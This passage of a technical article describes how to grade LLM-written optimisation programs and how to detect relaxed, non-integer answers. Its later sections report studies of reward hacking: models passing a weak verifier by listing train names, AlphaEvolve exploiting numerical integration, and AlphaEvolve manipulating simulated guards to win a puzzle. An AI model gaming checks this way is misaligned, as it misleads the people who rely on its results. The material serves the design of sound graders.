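Li and Hai's paper contains a more realistic fixed-cost instance, in which a bakery chain chooses among three depots to supply four stores. Opening Aston costs $840 a week and provides capacity for 260 crates, Brook costs $610 for 190, and Carle costs $700 for 220. The best plan opens Brook and Carle and costs $2,760, including delivery. If the model limits each depot's shipments to its capacity times its opening decision, the relaxation opens 35% of Aston, 95% of Brook and 45% of Carle for about $2,457,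 which is 11% less than the best plan.

That gap depends on how the constraints are written. Many modellers also cap each depot-to-store shipment at the store's demand times the depot's opening decision. The integer optimum stays the same, but the relaxed cost rises to about $2,730, and the gap shrinks to just over 1%. A grader with a 5% tolerance would then accept the relaxed answer. Before relying on a probe, its author should calculate the relaxed value for the tightest formulation a good modeller might write.

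### Hidden and varied probes

A program can pass a fixed probe without solving it. If the ten-vertex graph is public, a one-line program can return 9 for it. A model trained on the same few instances thousands of times can learn their answers, and the reward will rise whether or not its programs enforce integrality.

Probes with random data make this harder. The generator below gives each vertex of a complete graph a random cost:

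```
def clique_probe(n, seed):                 # n at least 4
    rng = random.Random(seed)
    cost = [rng.randint(20, 40) for v in range(n)]
    edges = [(u, v) for v in range(n) for u in range(v)]
    rng.shuffle(edges)
    optimum = sum(cost) - max(cost)
    relaxed_limit = sum(cost) / 2
    return cost, edges, optimum, relaxed_limit
```

The best cover leaves out only the vertex with the highest cost, so the grader can compute the optimum without running a solver. Setting every variable to ½ gives a relaxed solution with half the total cost, so the relaxed optimum can't be higher than that. With ten vertices and these costs, the gap is always at least 38%.

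Random costs alone don't stop a program from recognising a complete graph and applying the same formula. The grader can hide the complete graph by adding other vertices and edges, though it then needs a solver to find the optimum. The grader should also choose the data after the submission arrives.

The probes must also vary in size, because small ones won't trigger a fallback that runs only after a timeout. A sound program can time out on large probes, so a timeout should count as a failure to solve the probe, not as evidence of a relaxation.

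Many programs that language models write for word problems have no input to vary, because the model copied the numbers from the text into the code. Li and Hai avoid this by having a language model first extract every number and its role, such as a capacity or a cost. The model that writes the formulation can refer to these quantities only by name, so a tester can change any of them and solve again.

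### Comparing the structure of two models

A test instance detects a missing integer declaration only when the omission changes the result. Comparing the submitted model with a trusted one detects the omission even when there is no integrality gap.

*ORGEval* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) turns each model into a graph with a node for each variable and constraint. An edge connects a variable to each constraint that contains it and is labelled with the variable's coefficient in that constraint. Each variable node's label includes the variable's objective coefficient and whether it must be an integer. Two models count as equivalent if renaming and reordering their variables and constraints makes them identical.

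ORGEval compares two graphs with a version of the Weisfeiler-Lehman test, which gives each node a colour based on its label, then repeatedly updates that colour from its neighbours' colours. If the final colour counts differ, the models differ. Leaving out the integer types in the triangle changes the labels of all three variables, so the counts differ from the start. ORGEval therefore detects a dropped integrality requirement without an added test.

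Equal colour counts do not always prove that two graphs are the same. Wang and colleagues prove that they do for graphs they call symmetric decomposable. In such a graph, the nodes that share a colour with another node must split into unconnected groups, each with the same set of colours and no colour twice. The triangle fails this condition because each variable appears in two constraints of the same colour, which can't both belong to its group. Comparing colour counts still detects missing integer types, since different counts always prove that two graphs differ.

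In Wang and colleagues' experiments, ORGEval's verdicts were 100% consistent when the numerical data changed, and the test ran much faster than solving the models, especially on difficult problems. Consistent verdicts can still be wrong, however, and ORGEval defines equivalence so strictly that it rejects a model with an added slack variable. It would also reject the sound four-machine program with continuous units if the reference model declared them as integers. Because ORGEval compares models, it can't detect a solver call that ignores the integer types.

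### Searching for a separating solution

ORSMT, the tool that records the model at the solver call, also allows for different formulations. It uses an SMT solver, a program that decides whether a set of logical and arithmetic conditions can all hold at once. For a written model A and the code's model B, it asks two questions:

- Does any assignment satisfy A but not B?
- Does any assignment satisfy B but not A?

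If both answers are no, the two models allow the same solutions. ORSMT then checks whether they rank those solutions in the same order. Helper variables don't need to match, because the comparison covers only the main decisions.

Suppose A declares the triangle's variables as binary and B leaves them continuous. The assignment (½, ½, ½) satisfies B but not A, so it separates the models. It would also separate them on the path, even though the relaxed and integer optima are the same there. Zhang and colleagues call this a domain or bound difference, meaning that the separating assignment satisfies the constraints but violates a variable's declaration.

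ORSMT has to match the variables of the two models before it can compare them. According to the ORSMT paper, a type mismatch can prevent the match and leave the comparison undecided. A grader that uses the tool should therefore treat an undecided result caused by variable types as a warning.

ORSMT also can't detect a missing requirement by comparing the two models if both omit it. It can catch the omission only if someone states the requirement formally, based on the problem's text (for example, "trips are whole numbers"). ORSMT then checks each model against it separately.

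A separate check tests the program's reported result against the code's own model. It finds a report error if no feasible solution matches the reported decisions, if no matching solution has the reported value, or if a better solution exists. If the model is relaxed, the triangle result passes, with three variables at one half and a total of 1.5. If the code declares binary variables but the solver ignored that restriction, the same result fails because no cover has those values. The check therefore detects relaxed solver calls, which a comparison of models misses.

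Zhang and colleagues tested ORSMT on 3,034 problems from twelve benchmarks, with one answer from each of six Qwen2.5 models. Of the 18,204 answers, the tool proved the written model and the code equivalent in 7,867 cases and different in 1,905. Most of the others lacked a usable model or program. Differences between the written model and the code fell from 33.2% of answers for the smallest language model to 3.4% for the largest. Report errors fell less, from 17.4% to 13.6%. The report check compared decimals exactly, so some of these errors are probably due to rounding in the printed output.

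With a ten-second limit, the tool decided 94.6% of the 3,034 benchmark problems, and its median time was 0.65 seconds. It decided only four of the 14 problems with 1,000 or more constraints.

ORSMT can also rebuild the code from the written model, or the written model from the code when only the code is usable. This raised the share of matching answers from 43.2% to 86.4%, but matching answers can still be wrong. In the sample answer to the tyre problem, only the code had the integer types, so rebuilding it from the written model would turn a correct program into a relaxed one. One of ORSMT's settings guards against this by keeping the original result.

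### Testing a program with chosen points

Constraint injection tests whether a program's model accepts a particular solution. Luo, He and colleagues developed it in *Beyond Objective Equivalence* (2026) for vehicle routing, where trucks visit customers from a depot. They replace the program's objective with a constant, add constraints that fix the routes, and run the solver. A correct model must accept a feasible set of routes and reject one that breaks a single kind of constraint.

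In one test, the researchers disconnect three customers from the depot and join them in a loop. A model that accepts the loop lacks the constraint that forbids such detached routes. In another test, they set the truck capacity to 17.48 and move a customer from the second truck to the first, which changes the loads from 14.5 and 16.1 to 18.0 and 12.6. The first truck is then overloaded, so a correct model must reject the plan.

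A relaxed program passes most tests of this kind. It accepts the feasible routes because every integer solution also satisfies the relaxation, and it rejects the loop because the loop breaks a linear constraint. But it can fail the overload test when the trucks are identical, because the injected constraints keep each route together without fixing which truck drives it. The relaxed model can then assign half of each route to each truck, giving both a load of 15.3, which is within capacity. The grader would correctly reject the program but misreport the fault as a missing capacity constraint.

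A fractional point tests integrality directly. It must satisfy every linear constraint, including any that the program added to tighten its relaxation. The average of two feasible integer solutions always does, as long as the program allows both of them. On the path, one cover consists of the middle vertex and another of the two ends, so their average is (½, ½, ½):

```
m.minimise(0)
for var, value in zip(x, [0.5, 0.5, 0.5]):
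    m.add_constraint(var == value)
m.solve()          # with the submission's own settings
```

A model that enforces integrality is now infeasible, while a relaxed one has a solution. This works even though the path has no integrality gap. The grader must keep the submission's solver settings, or it will miss a call that relaxes integrality. It also needs a mapping from variables to decisions, and it should use fractional values only for variables that must be integers. A correct program may exclude one of the two solutions to avoid searching equivalent plans twice, so the grader should first test that the program accepts both.

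Luo and colleagues used constraint injection, together with a comparison of optimal values, to select training examples and to reward the model during training. The resulting model, VRPCoder, has 8 billion parameters. On their benchmark of 21 kinds of routing problem, it solved 93% at the first attempt, 28 percentage points more than Claude Sonnet 4.5. This is evidence that the checks are useful in training, but it doesn't measure how many faulty programs they catch.

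### Testing how the answer responds to new data

Li and Hai's falsification battery tests a model without a reference answer, by changing the numbers in a problem and checking whether the optimum moves as optimisation theory requires. For example, a larger budget can't make the best plan worse, and a higher demand can't make it cheaper. If an activity becomes extremely expensive, the result must be the same as if that activity were removed. A correct model always passes, apart from numerical limits, so a failure proves that the model doesn't fit the roles assigned to the numbers.

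Li and Hai planted 6,947 errors of eleven kinds in 326 reference models from NL4OPT. The battery flagged none of the correct models, whereas an earlier method that looks for small responses flagged 54.9% of them. The battery caught 56.1% of the errors in five basic groups: reversed constraints, missing constraints, swapped limits, missing objective terms, and minimising instead of maximising. It caught 40.4% of the 1,321 errors that left the optimal value unchanged. A full check took about 25 solver runs and 0.014 seconds per model.

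The researchers also prove what the battery can't detect:

- Multiplying the whole objective by a positive number has no effect on any test. This is harmless, because the best plan stays the same.
- An extra constraint is invisible if it never limits the solution on any tested instance.
- If a single number is wrong by a constant factor, as in a unit error, only a test that swaps the data of two similar activities can expose it.

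Without a trusted reference structure, the overall detection rate fell from 44.5% to 29.2%, and for missing constraints it fell to zero.

None of the eleven planted errors is a dropped integrality requirement, and the battery of tests would not catch one. The tests check where each number enters the model and how the optimum changes when the data change, and a relaxed model behaves correctly on both. If the tyre company has to deliver 201 tyres instead of 200, the relaxed total rises from 25 to 25.125 trips, which is the right direction. One test solves the relaxation, but only to check that its value is at least as good as the program's. A relaxed program passes this test because the two values are equal.

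The same runs could also reveal the error if the grader checked that the number of trips is whole. A total of 25.125 fails this check, although the original relaxed total of 25 would pass. Small changes in the data therefore make the check much stronger when the objective must be an integer. When the objective can be fractional, the grader can run a probe with a known gap between the integer and relaxed optima, and require the program's value to be strictly worse than that of its own relaxation. This test can reject correct programs, because a very good formulation may have no gap. For example, it would reject a correct program that includes the constraint x₁ + … + x₁₀ ≥ 9 for the ten-vertex graph.

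### Language models as reviewers

Opt-Verifier uses language models to review a formulation. One agent lists the constraints that the problem implies, and another compares them with the generated model. For the fishery problem, the list includes "integer trips", although the problem text specifies a linear program and never mentions whole trips. The comparison can therefore reveal a missing integer type, but it is not guaranteed to.

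For large problems, Opt-Verifier also creates a toy instance. In an example with 10 warehouses and 20 customers, it solves the optimisation model on invented data, and a language model describes and judges the solution. The language model detected that warehouses 5 and 6 were closed but still supplied customers, so the optimisation model lacked a constraint allowing only open warehouses to supply customers.

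The same review could expose a relaxed model if the output showed a warehouse as 0.4 open. But the description in this example calls each warehouse open or not open, which could hide the fraction. The relaxed solution to the invented data might also contain only whole numbers. The toy instance should therefore be one whose relaxed and integer optimal values are known to differ, and ordinary code should test the raw values before a language model describes them.

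The evidence on accuracy is mixed. Liu and colleagues tested the reviewers on 30 correct models and 270 they had deliberately damaged. Precision, normally the share of rejected models that are wrong, ranged from 83% to 93%. Since 90% of the models were wrong, a reviewer that rejected everything would have had 90% precision. On genuine mistakes by language models, the review of solutions found 95% of variable errors, a category that includes more than missing integer types. When Zhang and colleagues ran Opt-Verifier's structural review on their own data, it flagged 86.9% of the pairs in which the written model and the code differed, but also 58.2% of the pairs in which the two were equivalent.

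Language-model reviewers seem particularly weak at judging integrality. Li and Hai asked DeepSeek-V4-flash to judge 132 faulty models and 60 correct ones, taking the majority vote of five answers per model. It caught 93.2% of the faulty models and wrongly rejected 11.7% of the correct ones. When the judges they tested wrongly faulted a model, it was usually for using continuous variables where the judge claimed integers were needed, although the reference solution required none. A grader can use these judgments to decide which programs to examine, but it should confirm the fault with a probe or a fractional point before failing a program.

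## Telling gaming from modelling errors and sound relaxations

Suppose two workers must split two jobs, one job each. A program returns ½ for every pairing of a worker with a job, along with the correct minimum cost. Nobody can carry out that plan, but a reader can't tell from the output why the program returned it. The language model that wrote the program may have relied on a theorem that guarantees whole numbers, or openly offered the result as an approximation. Or it may have left out the integer types by mistake, or relaxed the problem because the grader would accept the answer.

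| Case | Observable signs | How to score it |
|---|---|---|
| Sound relaxation | The constraints have a structure that guarantees whole-number corners, and the solver returns a corner | Pass if the solution passes the exact recheck, whatever the variable types |
| Disclosed approximation | The output labels the value as a bound or an estimate | Score any valid rounded solution on its recomputed objective; fail a fractional plan, but don't count it as gaming |
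| Modelling error | The integer type is missing even where this costs the program its reward, and a reminder fixes it | Fail |
| Shortcut | The relaxation appears when the grader can't detect it, or the reasoning mentions what the grader checks | Fail, and record the evidence separately |

If the problem's wording leaves open whether fractions are allowed, the grader's author has to settle that before using these categories.

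### Relaxations that give whole numbers

A matrix is totally unimodular if every square submatrix, formed by picking equally many rows and columns, has determinant −1, 0 or 1. If the constraint matrix A has this property and every right-hand side in b is a whole number, then every corner of the region

Ax ≤ b, x ≥ 0

has whole-number coordinates. The same holds if some constraints are equations. A linear program over such a region that has an optimal solution has one at a corner, so solving the relaxation is enough.

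The proof uses Cramer's rule. At a corner, the non-zero variables solve a square system Bx = b′, where B is a submatrix of A with a non-zero determinant and b′ contains the matching right-hand sides. Cramer's rule gives

xⱼ = det(Bⱼ) / det(B),

where Bⱼ is B with column j replaced by b′. The numerator is a whole number and the denominator is 1 or −1, so xⱼ is whole.

The constraint matrix for vertex cover on the triangle has rows (1, 1, 0), (0, 1, 1) and (1, 0, 1). Its determinant is 2, so the relaxation can have half-integer solutions, and at its optimum all three variables equal 1/2. Removing one edge turns the triangle into the path, whose constraint matrix is totally unimodular.

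For the two workers, let xᵢⱼ be 1 if worker i does job j:

minimise 3x₁₁ + 5x₁₂ + 4x₂₁ + 6x₂₂

subject to x₁₁ + x₁₂ = 1, x₂₁ + x₂₂ = 1, x₁₁ + x₂₁ = 1 and x₁₂ + x₂₂ = 1, with no variable negative.

Each variable appears in one worker constraint and one job constraint, so each column of the matrix has exactly two 1s. This makes the matrix totally unimodular, for any number of workers and jobs. Take any square submatrix:

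- If a column has no 1, the determinant is 0.
- If a column has a single 1, expanding along it leaves a smaller submatrix, to which the same argument applies.
- If every column has two 1s, the worker rows and the job rows have the same sum, so the determinant is 0.

The constraints leave one free variable, t, with x₁₁ = x₂₂ = t and x₁₂ = x₂₁ = 1 − t. Both ways of pairing workers with jobs cost 9, so the total is 9t + 9(1 − t) = 9 for every t between 0 and 1. A simplex method returns one of the corners, t = 0 or t = 1. An interior-point method moves through the inside of the region, and when solutions tie, the usual versions approach the one with the largest product of variables. Here that product is t²(1 − t)², which is largest at t = ½, so all four variables approach ½.

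AIMMS's *Barrier crossover* explains that interior-point algorithms do not produce a basic solution (a corner), and that a further step called crossover moves to one. AIMMS turns crossover on by default, so the answer with four halves usually means that someone switched it off or that the solver has no such step. A program can also break the tie by raising one cost by 0.001, which makes the optimum unique and therefore a corner. This can't make a worse plan optimal, because the original costs are whole numbers and different totals are at least 1 apart.

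A grader should pass the integer solution at the corner and fail the solution made of halves, although the same sound model produced both. An auditor who inspects the program needs more care, because the relaxed model allows every variable to equal ½ and would therefore fail the fractional-point test from the previous section. The test correctly detects continuous variables, but they are not an error in this model.

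One extra constraint can break the guarantee. Suppose the cost of x₁₁ falls to 2, so the pairing with t = 1 costs 8 and the other still costs 9. The cheaper pairing takes 10 hours of overtime, the other takes 4, and the firm allows 7. The optimum of the relaxation is then t = ½ at a cost of 8.5, while the only valid integer plan costs 9. Crossover doesn't help, because the point where every variable equals ½ is now a corner. A program with the comment "assignment problems don't need integer variables" would contain a modelling error, because it applies a true result about ordinary assignment problems to one with an added constraint.

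### Disclosed approximations

Relaxed bounds and rounding with a guarantee are sound methods as long as the output makes clear which number belongs to a valid solution.

Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*, give two good examples of disclosing when a result is not rigorous. They worked on 67 mathematical problems using AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs and an evaluator scores them. One problem was to find the largest object that can pass through a corridor with two turns. They report a volume of at least 1.81 as a rigorous result and 1.84 as an estimate. For another, spreading points over a sphere, they accepted any arrangement with an error below 10⁻⁸, but describe the results as high-precision candidates that still need certification.

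An optimisation program can label a relaxation bound by returning it in a separate field from the cost of its plan. If the required output is a single number, there is nowhere to put the label, so the benchmark's author should provide a field for it. A comment in the source code is weaker disclosure, since someone who reads only the output will miss it. The grader should still fail a fractional answer to an integer problem, even if it is labelled.

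### Modelling errors

Honest mistakes don't depend on what the grader checks. A model that omits integer types by mistake will do so both on the golf-cart problem, where a strict grader rejects the relaxed total of 28.57, and on problems with no integrality gap. It may also make the opposite mistake of restricting a continuous variable to integers, which usually makes the problem harder to solve and gains nothing.

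Inconsistency within an answer can also suggest carelessness, as in the sample answer to the tyre problem, where only the code had the integer types. A model trying to make the problem easier would have had little reason to include them there.

The grader should fail the relaxed answer anyway, and recording the missing integer type helps the developer fix it. Nobody has measured how often generated programs contain this error, so a researcher has no base rate to subtract from a count of relaxed answers.

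### Models that exploit incomplete verifiers

The best evidence on shortcuts comes from logic puzzles. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) studies reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a model earns a reward when an automatic check accepts its answer. The model is given descriptions of trains and their cars, and must find a general rule that separates eastbound from westbound trains, such as "a train is eastbound if it has a red car". A simple verifier only tests whether the rule labels the given trains correctly, so a model can pass by listing the eastbound trains by name.

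To detect this, the researchers test each answer a second time after renaming all the trains and cars. Colours and other attributes stay the same, so a real rule still works, but an answer that only lists names fails. They count an answer as a shortcut if it passes the original check but fails the renamed one. Each model attempted 1,000 tasks, split equally across four difficulty levels.

| Model | Trained with verifiable rewards | Hardest tasks solved with a real rule | Shortcuts, all tasks |
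|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Presumed | 50% | 4 |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | Presumed | 44% | 83 |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | Presumed | 23% | 32 |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | Presumed | 8% | 0 |
| GPT-5 nano | Presumed | 3% | 368 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | Yes | 2% | 13 |
| Olmo 3, two sizes | Yes | 0–2% | 0 |
| Ministral 3, three sizes | No | 2–7% | 0 |
| GPT-5 chat, GPT-4.5 and three GPT-4 models | Presumed not | 0–14% | 0 |

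Shortcuts were much more common on difficult tasks, with about 40 in the easier half of the benchmark and about 460 in the harder half. But GPT-5 nano accounts for nearly three quarters of them. For GPT-5 mini, more reasoning effort led to more shortcuts, but it also raised the share of the hardest tasks solved with a real rule from 8% to 44%.

Helff and colleagues conclude that shortcuts are specific to models trained with verifiable rewards. The table only partly supports this, because two Olmo models had this training but took no shortcuts, and OpenAI's training methods are presumed. Olmo 3.1, which had more of this training than Olmo 3, took some shortcuts.

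Their training experiment is stronger evidence. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model for about 500 steps, changing only the check that supplied the reward. When the simple check supplied it, scores on the two checks rose together until about step 250 and then diverged. By the end, the model scored about 3.5 points out of 10 higher on the simple check than on the renamed one. When the renamed check supplied the reward, the difference stayed near zero. The incomplete check therefore caused the shortcuts in this setting, though the experiment covers only one small model and one kind of task.

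The AlphaEvolve work contains several similar loopholes. Some problems require a function to be positive everywhere, but a program can test only a finite number of points. Georgiev and colleagues name such tests as one source of a "cheating phenomenon". A simple illustration is x(x − 1), which is zero or positive at every whole number but equals −¼ at x = ½, so a verifier that tested only whole numbers would miss the negative values.

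In the first problem the researchers tried, the score depended on numerical integration, which estimates an area from a limited number of points. AlphaEvolve always ended up finding a highly irregular function that exploited this method and received an impossibly high score. The researchers say they would now allow only step functions with fixed step sizes. For another problem, they compared a fast floating-point verifier, which they call leaky, with a slower one that used rational arithmetic.

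Neither study tested whether models exploit loose integrality checks. They make it plausible that training would favour relaxed answers if a grader accepted them and they were easier to produce, but they give no estimate of how often this happens. The incentive may also be weaker than with train names, because a list of train names always passes the simple check, while a relaxed answer passes an objective-only grader on just some problems, unless the grader ignores variable types.

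A model also has to come across a loophole during training before a reward can reinforce its use. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) examines this for language-model judges. It starts from published ways to fool them and identifies which ones a model exploits when trained against a particular judge. Graders written as code may behave differently.

Researchers could easily adapt the train experiment by training two copies of a model on integer programs, one with objective-only grading and the other with the exact recheck, and scoring both copies under both graders. Honest errors would create some difference between each copy's two scores from the start, so the important measurement is how much that difference grows during training.

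### Evidence of intent

Even when a program exploits a clear loophole, that doesn't prove the model understood the loophole. AlphaEvolve keeps programs that score well, including any that exploit the evaluator by accident, and reinforcement learning can select behaviour in the same way. In a tiling problem, Georgiev and colleagues asked for a method that worked for grids of every size but scored it only on perfect squares. The resulting program was optimal on perfect squares and unreliable elsewhere. They attribute this to their scoring, which never rewarded the general solution.

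Behaviour that changes with the check is better evidence of gaming, provided the experiment separates the effect of knowing about the check from that of being reminded of the integer requirement. Telling a model that the grader tests every variable for integrality also reminds it that the variables must be whole numbers. The invented figures below show how three prompts could separate the two effects.

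| Prompt | Relaxed programs if the model forgets | Relaxed programs if it takes a shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Whole numbers implied; grader compares totals | 30% | 30% |
| Whole numbers stated; grader compares totals | 5% | 30% |
| Whole numbers stated; grader tests every variable | 5% | 5% |

A drop between the first two prompts suggests forgetting, and a drop between the last two suggests a response to the grader. Each prompt needs many samples because programs can differ by chance. Helff and colleagues' renaming test can't distinguish forgetting from a response to the grader, since it checks a single answer in two ways without changing what the model knows. They acknowledge that the test can't tell an explicit strategy from one that emerges without being represented in the model's reasoning.

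Statements in the reasoning or the code can be more direct evidence. A comment such as "the checker only compares totals, so the relaxation will do" is strong evidence of a shortcut. "The matrix is totally unimodular" is a mathematical claim that an auditor can check, and if it is false, the model may have made a mistake rather than taken a shortcut.

AlphaEvolve stated its intent unusually clearly in a puzzle where its programs questioned guards, played by cheap language models, to find a $110 prize. It soon found a logically perfect strategy, but this earned only $83 on average because the guards misunderstood the complicated questions. Rewording the questions raised the average to $94. In its reasoning, AlphaEvolve then proposed attacking the simulation instead of playing by the puzzle's rules, and manipulative questions eventually earned the full $110. The manipulation began after honest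 attempts had fallen short, which also supports reading this as gaming.

The absence of such a statement proves little, because companies often withhold a model's reasoning and code need not include an explanation of its purpose. Apparent disguise is also ambiguous. GPT-5 once listed individual cars inside something that looked like a general rule, which Helff and colleagues interpret as a possible sign of pressure to conceal the shortcut. But the task required the answer to be a rule, so the model may only have been following the format. Printing 0.5 as a whole number may likewise be an attempt to hide a fraction or just a common formatting habit.

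A false claim in the final report matters most when the model had evidence against it. "Optimal integer solution found" could be an honest mistake if the solver returned the status "optimal" and every value was whole. It is much harder to excuse if the program printed fractional values and the model discussed them in its reasoning. Neither study compares models' final reports with what their code did, so there is no measurement of how often such claims accompany relaxed answers.

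### Grading an answer and measuring gaming

A grader doesn't need to decide whether an invalid answer came from gaming or an honest error. Assigning 1/2 to each vertex of the triangle doesn't give a vertex cover, and the exact recheck rejects it without examining the model's reasoning. Giving gaming and honest errors the same failing score also removes the reward for both. An extra penalty for suspected gaming would punish some honest mistakes, and in training it could teach a model to leave out incriminating comments while still relaxing the problem.

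The number of rejected answers doesn't measure how often models game graders, because it includes honest errors and misses shortcuts on problems with no integrality gap, where the relaxed answer may be correct. Suppose an audit of 1,000 programs finds 100 unsound relaxations, and in 20 of them the model's reasoning mentions the grader's weakness. The evidence then supports a gaming rate of at least 2% and at most 10%, assuming the audit found every relaxation and interpreted the 20 statements correctly. Narrowing that range requires an experiment that changes the grader's check.
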